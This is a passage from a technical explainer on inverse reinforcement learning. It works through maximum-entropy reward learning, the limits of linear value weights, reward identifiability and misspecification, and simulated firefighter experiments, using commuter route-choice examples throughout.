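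They look for a distribution over trajectories that earns, on average, as much of each value as the observed trips. Many distributions do so, and they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This keeps the model from favouring any route more than the data require. The problem is to maximise

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

while keeping the average alignments equal to the observed ones. The standard method introduces a multiplier wᵢ for each value and sets the derivative to zero. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives

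P(τ) = exp(w₁A₁(τ) + w₂A₂(τ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers turn out to be the weights. Routes with equal weighted sums are equally likely, and each extra point makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. With only two routes, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a driver with weights of 2 and 1 takes the highway on 55 per cent of her trips.

The same weights also make the observed trips as probable as possible. For a single trip τ,

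∂ log P(τ)/∂wᵢ = Aᵢ(τ) − E[Aᵢ]

where E[Aᵢ] is the model's average alignment with value i under the current weights. If the driver's trips are more efficient than the model's, the weight for efficiency should go up.

A large map has far too many routes to list them all for this average, so the algorithm works through the states instead.

1. Guess the weights and compute R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) for every step.
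2. Compute the soft-optimal policy π from these equations, with V = 0 at the destination:

   Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over s′

   V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over a

   π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

3. Count expected visits. If Dₜ(s) is the probability of being in s at time t, then

   Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Dₜ(s) π(a | s) T(s, a, s′), summed over s and a

   and the expected number of times the agent takes a in s is μ̂(s, a) = Σ Dₜ(s) π(a | s), summed over t.
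4. Compare these counts with μ(s, a), the average counts in the demonstrations, and adjust each weight, with λ as the learning rate:

   wᵢ ← wᵢ + λ Σ (μ(s, a) − μ̂(s, a)) Rᵢ(s, a)

5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until the weights settle.

The sum in step 4 is the observed average alignment with value i minus the model's average. The weights stop changing when the model accumulates as much alignment with each value as the driver does.

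The policy is "soft" because V(s) depends on all the continuations from s instead of only the best one. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B. At the first junction, one exit leads to a single route and the other leads to a fork between the other two. If each route scores 0, V is log 2 at the fork, so the policy chooses the exit to the fork with probability 2/3, and each route has probability 1/3. An earlier model, which used only the best continuation after each action, would give the single route probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each.

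A drawback of treating all routes equally is that the model predicts more drivers will take a road when the map splits it into two nearly identical ones, even though the split gives drivers almost no benefit.

### An update worked by hand

Suppose the driver with weights of 2 and 1 can also take a country road, and her choices follow the maximum-entropy formula exactly. The learner starts by guessing that both weights are 1.

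| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Driver's share of trips | Learner's first prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Country road | −2.4 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The driver's trips average −2.08 on efficiency and −1.41 on sustainability, while the model's average −2.14 and −1.32, so her trips are more efficient and less sustainable than predicted. With a learning rate of 1, the update raises the efficiency weight to 1.05 and lowers the sustainability weight to 0.91. The second change is in the wrong direction, since the true sustainability weight is 1, but later rounds correct it. On a deterministic map, every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum, and in this example only weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability reproduce the driver's averages.

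The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently the driver chooses. With weights of 20 and 10, she would still trade five minutes for a litre, but she would take the highway on 87 per cent of trips instead of 40 per cent. If she always took it, larger weights would always fit her log better, as with yes-or-no comparisons. Even the ratios between the weights may not be unique, because different ratios can produce the same behaviour.

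### From taxi drivers to human values

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a map with more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 totals, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They learned one set of weights for all the drivers and used it to predict the routes of 7,403 other trips from each trip's start and destination.

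| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Best continuation after each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin method searches for weights under which the observed routes score much higher than all alternatives. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes such methods as highly effective when one reward function is clearly better than the others. Ziebart and colleagues argue that there is often no such reward function when behaviour is imperfect.

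These results support linear weights as a way to predict routes, though nearly half of the predictions missed more than a tenth of the route. The weights apply to features of roads, not to human values, and a dislike of left turns could reflect a concern for time, safety or comfort. Ziebart and colleagues converted the learned weights into seconds, which is a good way to avoid the problem with units. For example, each additional road segment, whatever its length, counted against a route as much as an extra 1.4 seconds would.

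Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Training still starts from the difference in visits, but multiplies it by the derivative of the network's output with respect to each parameter. They point out that the 2008 method is the special case of a network with a single linear output. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the 2015 algorithm in their second stage, but their network is a single linear layer with one weight per value, and its inputs are the learned value rewards instead of road features.

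The two earlier versions also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Wulfmeier and colleagues average V over the possible next states, as in step 2. Ziebart and colleagues average exp V and take the logarithm, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. The methods agree on a deterministic road map, but they differ on the earlier level crossing, which is worth −5 nine times out of ten and −25 otherwise. Wulfmeier's method values it at −7, while Ziebart's values it at about −5.1, which nearly ignores the chance of a train. An observer who used Ziebart's method would expect people to take more risks than their values justify.

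### Choices that no weights explain

The maximum-entropy algorithm returns weights even if linear weights don't describe the driver. One way to test whether they do is to check that her exchange rate between values stays constant.

A driver with strict priorities always takes the faster route and considers fuel only when there is a tie. On a fixed map, a large enough weight on travel time can reproduce her choices. If the times of any two routes are either equal or at least 0.1 minutes apart, and no two routes differ by more than 2 litres of fuel, a model that values a litre at more than zero but less than three seconds will always choose as she does. But the model can fail on another map with smaller differences in time, and it represents her refusal to trade time for fuel as a willingness to trade at a very low rate.

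Even with only three routes, a threshold can lead a driver to a choice that no fixed exchange rate between time and fuel explains. Suppose she wants to arrive within 20 minutes and otherwise to save as much fuel as she can. The city route takes 18 minutes and 2.0 litres, the highway 21 minutes and 1.2 litres, and a ring road 19 minutes and 1.8 litres, so she takes the ring road. If she were trading time against fuel at a fixed rate, preferring the ring road to the city route would mean that saving 0.2 litres is worth an extra minute to her, so a litre is worth more than 5 minutes. Preferring it to the highway would mean that saving 2 minutes is worth an extra 0.6 litres, so a litre is worth less than about 3.3 minutes, which contradicts the first condition.

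The same thing happens to a driver who wants balance. Suppose three routes score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5) on comfort and sustainability, and she takes the third every day because each of the others completely neglects one value. The weighted sum for her route is 1.5(w₁ + w₂). The sums for the other two average 2(w₁ + w₂), so unless both weights are 0, at least one of them is higher than hers.

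Maximum-entropy learning gives strange results for this driver. A driver who chose among the three routes at random would average 1.83 on each value, but she gets only 1.5, so the algorithm lowers both weights. If negative weights are allowed, both become negative, which implies that she dislikes comfort and sustainability. If they are not allowed, the best-fitting weights are both 0, which implies that she cares about neither. If the weights must add up to 1, the best fit is one half each, which predicts that she takes her usual route on 23 per cent of days.

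*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the policies that are best for some set of weights the convex hull. The convex hull can leave out options on the Pareto front, which contains every option that no other option beats on one value without doing worse on another. The balanced route is on the Pareto front but not in the convex hull. In their paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulate only agents from the convex part of the front, so their simulations don't cover agents that prefer an option like the balanced route.

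### Does tossing a coin help?

A common reply is that nobody needs the balanced route, because a driver who tosses a coin between the other two averages (2, 2), which is better on both values. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, in general, mixing two policies averages their expected returns. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that with random policies, the achievable averages form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Deterministic policies can reach all its corners, according to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024). An agent who cares about average returns and wants more of every value can therefore always do at least as well by mixing policies from the convex hull.

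This is a good answer for someone who cares about averages over many trips. After 100 commutes, an even split between the extreme routes totals (200, 200), while the balanced route totals (150, 150). But in the model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a value system ranks individual trajectories, and a driver who tosses a coin never makes a trip that scores (2, 2). If she judges each trip by the value it serves worst, all her trips score 0, while the balanced route would score 1.5. Someone who chooses only once, such as a patient deciding between treatments, cannot offset that choice with later ones.

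Linear weights also don't explain why anyone would split her trips evenly. With equal weights, she is indifferent between the two extreme routes and every mixture of them, and with any other weights she prefers one of the extremes. Someone who insists on an even split prefers to raise the lower of the two averages.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats that preference as the objective and uses weights only to compute the best policy. Its method finds the weights that minimise the highest weighted sum any policy can reach. In the example, if comfort has weight w and sustainability has weight 1 − w, the highest sum is the larger of 4w and 4(1 − w). This is lowest at w = ½, where it equals 2, the score that an even split achieves on each value.

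*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends Tchebycheff scalarisation, which ranks options by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is (4, 4) and both weights are 1, the largest shortfall is 2.5 for the balanced route and 4 for the extremes, so the balanced route ranks first. This rule isn't linear either, so Skalse and Abate's theorem on multi-objective tasks rules out an equivalent per-step reward on the same states.

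Randomising therefore helps an engineer who wants good average results, but it doesn't explain why a driver takes the balanced route every day.

### Weights that change with the context

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a driver may generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. If the state shows whether she is in such an area, the modeller can use one set of weights there and another elsewhere. Each step still has a single reward, so the rewards can be summed over the trajectory and the learning algorithm still works.

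But a trip's totals for each value no longer determine its score. Suppose efficiency has weight 1 and sustainability has weight 2 in town, and the weights are swapped outside it.

| Trip | In town | Outside town | Totals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −1.5) | (−2, −2) | −2.5 − 2.5 = −5 |
| Second | (−0.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−2, −2) | −3.5 − 3.5 = −7 |

Both trips take the same time and fuel, but the second is worse because it burns more of its fuel in town. This violates the linear-weights assumption as stated for whole trajectories. The modeller can restore the assumption by splitting efficiency and sustainability into separate values for in town and elsewhere, making four in total.

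More contexts require more data. Three values and five contexts give 15 weights, which is few enough to print and discuss. A separate context for each of the 714 road segments would give 2,142 weights, which could fit almost any pattern of behaviour. A context that depends on the past, such as already being late, also requires a larger state.

A change in the weights may also be hard to distinguish from an error in the grounding. A litre of fuel burnt in town may count as less sustainable because more people breathe the fumes. Doubling the grounding's penalty for fuel burnt in town has the same effect on the driver's reward as doubling her weight for sustainability there, so we cannot tell from her routes which explanation is right. Asking experts to compare sustainability alone could help us tell, because their answers don't depend on the weights.

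In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) had already learned context-dependent preferences from taxi drivers and used them to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a trip in progress. Their aim was prediction, whereas Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want people to be able to see from the weights what a driver cares about.

A neural network could replace the weighted sum. If it combines the value rewards separately at each step, its outputs can still be summed over the trip, and the method of Wulfmeier and colleagues can train it. If it instead combines the totals for the whole trip, planning has to track running totals, and the algorithm in its present form no longer applies.

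In either case the driver no longer has one exchange rate. The number of minutes she would give up to save a litre could depend on the street or on how her trip started. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect that using a network at this stage of their method would seriously harm interpretability. They prefer to explore linear weights that change under conditions people can read, such as a rule or a small decision tree. A driver could read and correct a rule like "in town, a litre is worth ten minutes; elsewhere, five."

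## What behaviour leaves undetermined about an agent's rewards

An observer who estimates a driver's weights from her routes assumes that she chooses rationally. In its strictest form, this assumption means that she always earns the highest total reward she can. If the observer's only other assumption is that rewards are additive, any behaviour is consistent with the two assumptions.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of 0 for every step is always one of them, because every trajectory then has the same total reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite this work when they call inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed, meaning that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

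Excluding the zero reward does little to narrow down an agent's possible rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. If all trajectories have n steps, following the policy gives a total of n, the highest possible. Any deterministic policy, even driving in circles, is therefore optimal for some such reward. When trips end on arrival, a longer trip could accumulate more reward, but a reward of 0 for the policy's action and −1 for any other avoids this problem.

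The rational-choice assumption rules out some behaviour only if the rewards are restricted. The linear-weights assumption restricts them once the rewards for each value are known. As long as at least one weight is positive, the model then rules out a driver choosing a route that is slower, less comfortable and less sustainable than another.

### One state and three actions

The driver with three ways to work faces a single state with three actions, a, b and c. If she always chooses a, the observer can't tell from her log how she ranks b and c, and so can't predict what she will do when a is closed.

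A driver who makes mistakes reveals more. Suppose she chooses a on 70 per cent of days, b on 20 and c on 10, and her choices follow the maximum-entropy formula. Then

R(b) − R(c) = log(0.20/0.10) ≈ 0.69

and R(a) exceeds R(b) by about 1.25. These estimates need many days of data if one action is rare. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a bound on the error of the estimated reward grows as the rarest action becomes less likely.

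With several states there is a further ambiguity, because she may choose an action for its own sake or for where it leads.

### Potential shaping

Let φ be a function that assigns a number to each state and is 0 where trips end. Potential shaping replaces the reward r for a step from s to s′ with

r′ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over a trajectory from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted additions are

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + [γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿφ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹φ(sₙ₋₁)]

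The terms for the states in the middle cancel, leaving γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀). Since φ(sₙ) is 0, the total for every trajectory from s₀ changes by the same amount, −φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the same. This also holds if the trajectory never ends and γ is below 1, because γⁿφ(sₙ) then shrinks to 0. Randomness doesn't change this either, because the additions cancel along every possible trajectory.

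Adding 5 for driving onto a bridge and subtracting 5 for driving off it is potential shaping without discounting, with φ = 5 on the bridge and 0 elsewhere. If φ is instead the highest total reward the driver can still earn, shaping turns rewards into advantages. On the straight road, we therefore can't tell from her routes whether she dislikes spending time on the road or likes heading towards one particular house.

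This matters when the roads change. Suppose a driver can go home through a tunnel or over a bridge, each taking 5 minutes. The tunnel comes out at the north gate, 5 minutes from home, and the bridge leads to the south gate, 15 minutes from home. Her reward is −0.1 per minute. We can shape this reward without discounting, using φ = −1 at the junction where she chooses, −0.5 at the north gate and −1.5 at the south gate.

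| Step | Her reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bridge | −0.5 | −1 |
| North gate to home | −0.5 | 0 |
| South gate to home | −1.5 | 0 |

The tunnel trip's total reward is higher by 1 under both rewards, so the maximum-entropy formula predicts in both cases that she takes it 73 per cent of the time. But if the shaped reward were hers, she would dislike the bridge and care about nothing else.

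Suppose the city rebuilds the exits so that the tunnel leads to the south gate and the bridge to the north gate. With her real rewards, the driver now takes the tunnel on 27 per cent of trips. An observer who had learned the shaped rewards for these four actions would still predict 73 per cent.

If the city only closes roads, the shaped reward still gives correct predictions, because the additions cancel for the remaining trips. The predictions can become wrong when familiar actions lead to new places. Knowing which features determine the reward can prevent this. For example, if the reward must be proportional to travel time, the shaped reward is ruled out, because it assigns different rewards to the tunnel and the bridge, which take equally long.

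### How many rewards fit the same behaviour?

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole set of consistent rewards for agents that maximise discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices. Such an agent follows the soft-optimal policy from maximum-entropy learning, with λ and a discount factor added:

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

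where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

With unlimited data, the observer knows the policy π and the transition probabilities T, but not the value function V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function can serve as V, and that each choice gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping.

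Suppose a map has 714 road segments with three possible turns at the end of each, so there are 2,142 rewards to find. The probabilities of the three turns add up to 1, so the policy provides only two independent numbers per segment, or 1,428 in total. One number per segment, the value V, remains free. Setting V to 0 everywhere gives R = λ log π, the reward of a driver who enjoys her most frequent turns for their own sake and never thinks ahead.

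More sophisticated statistics can't distinguish two rewards that produce the same behaviour, because both produce the same data, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces, where behaviour still determines the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to its values on steps the agent never takes.

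Researchers often add a convention, called a normalisation, that selects one reward from the set. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how this works. A common normalisation in economics sets the reward for one action in each state to 0. If we do this for the bridge and for the drive home from each gate, the tunnel gets a reward of 1. The resulting reward reproduces the driver's choices but leads to the same wrong prediction after the city rebuilds the exits.

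*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead narrows the set of possible rewards by assuming that they are sparse (mostly 0) or low-rank (combinations of a few patterns). Sparsity may suit a task where only reaching a goal is rewarded, but it doesn't suit one where rewards reflect travel time, because every road takes time to travel.

### Learning from a second environment

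The change of exits would help an observer who had watched the driver both before and after it. Write t and b for the rewards of the tunnel and the bridge, and n and s for the rewards of driving home from the north and south gates. Before the change, her choices show that

(t + n) − (b + s) = 1

and afterwards they show that

(t + s) − (b + n) = −1

Adding the equations gives t = b, and subtracting them gives n − s = 1. The observer now knows that she doesn't mind the bridge and that the drive from the south gate is worse. The observer still can't tell how the reward is split between the two stages of the trip, because every trip includes one step from each.

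Cao and colleagues prove that if the same rewards guide behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover those rewards up to a constant. Two environments are sufficiently different if adding a constant is the only change to the rewards that counts as potential shaping in both. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the recovered rewards. Adding a constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best in their setting, where behaviour never ends, but it can when episodes differ in length.

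Rewards can also transfer without being fully determined. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that they transfer if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

Observing behaviour under two discount factors can serve the same purpose as observing it in two environments. An observer could compare a patient driver with an impatient one, but would have to know both discount factors and that the drivers have the same rewards. Someone who wants to find out how two drivers' values differ can't assume that their rewards are the same.

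A deadline can also help. The agent's last choice depends only on the immediate reward and any reward for the final state, while earlier choices also depend on later rewards. Cao and colleagues show that in some deterministic environments, an observer can determine the rewards up to a constant by watching how choices change as the deadline approaches. An environment qualifies if the agent can get from any state to any other and the lengths of its possible round trips have no common factor greater than 1. The observer must also know the reward for the final state, and the other rewards must not change over time. This could apply to a task of fixed length, but a driver's trip has no fixed length because it ends when she arrives.

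Rewards that depend only on the state are easier to recover, but behaviour still doesn't fully determine them on a road map. There, each segment has a single reward, whichever turn the driver takes at the end of it. For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour determines such rewards up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. On a map of directed segments, only roads that leave the same junction are linked. Without discounting, we could add 5 to the reward for every road into a junction and subtract 5 from the reward for every road out of it, and the driver would behave as before.

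### Choosing the tasks

An observer who can design the environments learns much faster. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person who has the same private rewards in every task, such as a concern for courtesy when driving. Each task adds rewards that the observer knows.

In this construction, the person can either stay in her present state forever or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. If she stays when the task adds nothing, her private reward for the state is at least 0. If she still stays when the task adds −0.5, her private reward is at least 0.5. Each task halves the remaining range, so for private rewards between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find each reward to within 0.01. The number of tasks needed doesn't depend on the number of states, because each task tests every state at once.

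Some environments, such as a city, can't be rebuilt for each question, so Amin and colleagues also study tasks that arrive in any order. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than a set amount ε. The learner tracks the region of rewards that are still possible and plans with the reward at its centre. Each correction cuts through that centre, so the region shrinks. If the reward has d unknown numbers, the learner needs at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) corrections, however many tasks it faces.

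The learner may never find out the person's rewards. If the same task comes up every day, it can do the task well by imitating the first demonstration forever, without learning anything more. Both results assume that the person's demonstrations are optimal.

### What other kinds of data add

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) classifies types of data by what each leaves undetermined about the reward in a single environment, even with unlimited data. The table applies the paper's results to rewards for state-action pairs and leaves out steps that can't occur or that no trajectory can reach.

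| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Routes of a driver who never errs | Any change that keeps the same turns optimal where she goes, and almost anything elsewhere |
| Routes of a driver whose errors follow a known formula | Potential shaping |
| Exact totals for complete trips | Potential shaping with φ = 0 at every starting point |
| Bradley–Terry choices between complete trips | Potential shaping with the same φ at every starting point |
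| Error-free choices between complete trips | The same, the overall scale, and possibly more |
| Bradley–Terry choices between clips of any length | Nothing |

The last row is a solution only if people judge clips by partial return, which the delivery study gives reason to doubt. It also requires comparisons with very short clips, even empty ones.

Combining two kinds of data helps when each rules out rewards that the other allows. The comparisons and routes that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use may both allow rewards that differ only by potential shaping, if the comparisons cover only complete trips and the choice of features doesn't exclude such shaping. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities in a single environment, and they suggest using several environments instead.

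Which type of query is most informative also depends on how many are allowed. When Larian and colleagues allowed only five queries, all of one type, demonstrations narrowed the set of possible rewards most, because each demonstration implies that many alternatives are no better. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed it most.

### Separating what someone wants from how she chooses

So far the observer has known how the driver turns rewards into choices. If he doesn't know this, he can explain her taking the city route every day in several ways. She may want to save time and choose well. She may want to save fuel and wrongly believe that the city route uses less. Or she may hate saving time and always do the opposite of what would suit her.

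Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. Whatever reward function we attribute to the person, some planner produces their behaviour from it. The simplest such planner outputs the person's actual policy for every reward function. Watching the person in more environments doesn't narrow down the reward function, because their policy already includes what they would do in all of them.

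One might hope to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, these pairs are among the simplest that fit:

- a reward of 0 everywhere, with a planner that has the policy built in;
- a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes, with a planner that maximises the immediate reward;
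- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises it.

Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate the policy, and these three contain little else. This remains true even if the driver is rational and has simple preferences. A program could work out what those preferences lead her to do and give a reward of 1 for doing it, which takes only a few extra instructions. Reversing both the preferences and the planner also takes only a few. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants to save time or waste it.

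Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible description of a person is more complex than these pairs, because it has to specify every bias. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their argument is qualitative, but the negative result doesn't depend on the conjecture, because simplicity can't single out the sensible description even if it is only about as complex as the pairs.

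Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour is hopeless. People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as reasonable choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them.

The model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues makes several assumptions about drivers. Assuming rational choice excludes planners that ignore or minimise the reward. Basing rewards on known values excludes rewarding a driver for whatever she does, and banning negative weights excludes drivers who want to waste time for its own sake. These assumptions are sensible for most drivers, but a good fit to a driver's routes doesn't confirm them.

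Relying on shared human judgement has limits too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and research in which the order of questions changed how people described their own values.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls, although Bob is betting confidently. She may want the money and have judged the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he will. Both explanations fit her call, but an observer who could follow the steps of her reasoning could tell which is right. The observer would have to know what those steps represent, which is much harder for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

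Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is also behaviour. It helps only if we assume that she is sincere and knows what she values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues rely on a similar assumption about the expert when they use comparisons to learn what each value means.

### When the model of mistakes is wrong

In practice, observers assume a formula for people's mistakes, and the formula may be wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate examined three common models of choice to see whether the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies when people don't choose as the model assumes. An observer who assumes that people never err can infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies if that assumption is at all wrong. The Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action depends on its total reward with the best continuation, is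 robust to many kinds of misspecification. An observer who uses it will still identify the best action in each state if people choose that action most often. When outcomes are uncertain, the maximum-entropy model is robust to some misspecification, but less than the Boltzmann-rational model.

An observer who assumes the wrong one of these models can misjudge an agent's rewards. On Ziebart and colleagues' map, a driver chooses between a single route and a fork that leads to two others. Suppose the single route is 3 minutes slower, which lowers its reward by 0.3, and the driver is Boltzmann-rational. She takes the single route on about 43 per cent of trips and each of the others on about 29 per cent. An observer who assumes the maximum-entropy model will infer that the single route's reward is higher by log(43/29), or about 0.39. If the routes differ only in travel time and weights can't be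 negative, he will estimate her weight on saving time as 0, although she prefers faster routes.

Later results are stricter about errors in the assumed model of behaviour. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, the maximum-entropy model can be wrong about how random the agent's choices are, but about nothing else. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

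These are general results about what can go wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how large the errors would be for a driver with three weights on known values. But the fork example shows that restricting the rewards doesn't remove the problem.

Some mistakes are also systematic. If a driver's navigation device doesn't show a new bypass, she will never take it, and the observer may conclude that she dislikes it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when the states omit something relevant, the learned reward can reflect beliefs, constraints and the effects of other people's choices as well as preferences. A driver who avoids a road because it is usually crowded may then seem to dislike the road itself.

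### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity does not matter for predicting behaviour in the same environment, because every reward in the set predicts the same choices. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* studies settings with several agents and similarly aims to find a reward that approximately preserves their strategic behaviour, rather than to recover the exact one.

A reward inferred in one environment may be wrong in a new one. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a model fitted to people's past decisions can fail when policy changes, because their decisions change too. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for rewards that may also depend on the next state. If the probabilities of an action's possible results change, a learned reward that fitted the old environment perfectly can give that action any expected reward. *Generalizing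 Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the centre of the set of rewards consistent with the behaviour. This is a reasonable way to choose among them, but the centre need not be the person's own reward.

Claims about what someone values need the most support. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, notes that we can use either of two physical theories if they make identical predictions. But the choice between two accounts of someone's preferences matters even when they predict the same behaviour, because someone who wants to help a driver needs to know whether she wants to save time or waste it.

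Even if the observer knows how she chooses and what each value means, her routes may not reveal all her weights. If a value depends only on the end points of a trip, as net height gained does, her commute would look the same whether she cared about it a great deal or not at all. Values that rise and fall together from route to route, as some do in the Shanghai experiment, cause a milder version of this problem.

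## Experiments on simulated agents and on people

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on simulated firefighters and drivers. They set the true rewards and weights themselves, so they could check directly whether the algorithms recovered them, which isn't possible with real drivers.

### Firefighters in a burning building

The simulated firefighter works in a burning high-rise and has two values. Professionalism means following good practice, and proximity means saving as many lives as possible, whatever the danger. Fixed rules determine the rewards.

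| Action | When | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate people | People are present | 1 − 0.2 × fire intensity − 0.1 × knowledge | 1.0 |
| Contain the fire | There is a fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | Equipment is ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | Equipment is not ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | It is not ready yet | 0.5 | −0.1 |
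| Update knowledge | Knowledge is poor | 1.0 | −0.5 |

An action earns −1 on both values if it is unnecessary, such as containing a fire that is already out, or if it leaves the firefighter incapacitated. Knowledge is 0 when she knows little about the building and 1 when she knows it well, so the printed formula makes evacuation slightly less professional when she knows more. The paper's text describes the opposite. This discrepancy doesn't affect the test, because the learner only has to recover whatever rules the simulation uses.

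The five state features the paper lists allow 400 combinations, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report 1,200 states and seven actions. These figures would fit a building with three floors and two extra actions for going up and down the stairs.

The weights affect behaviour through choices like the following one. Suppose the fire has intensity 3, the equipment is ready and the firefighter knows little about the building. Evacuating people earns 0.4 for professionalism and 1.0 for proximity, while containing the fire earns 0.8 and 0.2. If professionalism has weight w and proximity has weight 1 − w, the immediate rewards are

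evacuate: 1 − 0.6w

contain: 0.2 + 0.6w

These are equal when w is two thirds. A firefighter with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would evacuate people first, and one with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would contain the fire first. Later rewards also matter, so the actual switch may come at a different weight.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learned the grounding from 10,000 comparisons among 9,000 trajectories of 50 actions each. They then checked, for six sets of weights, whether the learned rewards ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories as the true rewards did. They counted total rewards within 0.04 of each other as ties. Averaged over ten repetitions, the rankings agreed on at least 98.7 per cent of pairs for every set of weights.

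The recovered weights were even more accurate. For the six simulated agents, whose weights ran from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2, every estimate was within 0.002 of the true weight. The small errors in the learned grounding therefore had little effect on these estimates.

The differences in behaviour behind these estimates are small, though. A firefighter who cares only about proximity averages a total of 4.26 on professionalism, compared with 4.89 for one who cares only about professionalism. Neighbouring agents in the series of six differ by about 0.13. The averages, each over 1,000 trajectories, varied by about 0.04 between repetitions, which is small enough to tell neighbours apart. With ten trajectories, the variation would be about 0.4. An observer could reduce it by allowing for the situation at the start of each trajectory, but ten fires would probably still be too few to tell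 weights of 0.6 and 0.4 from weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

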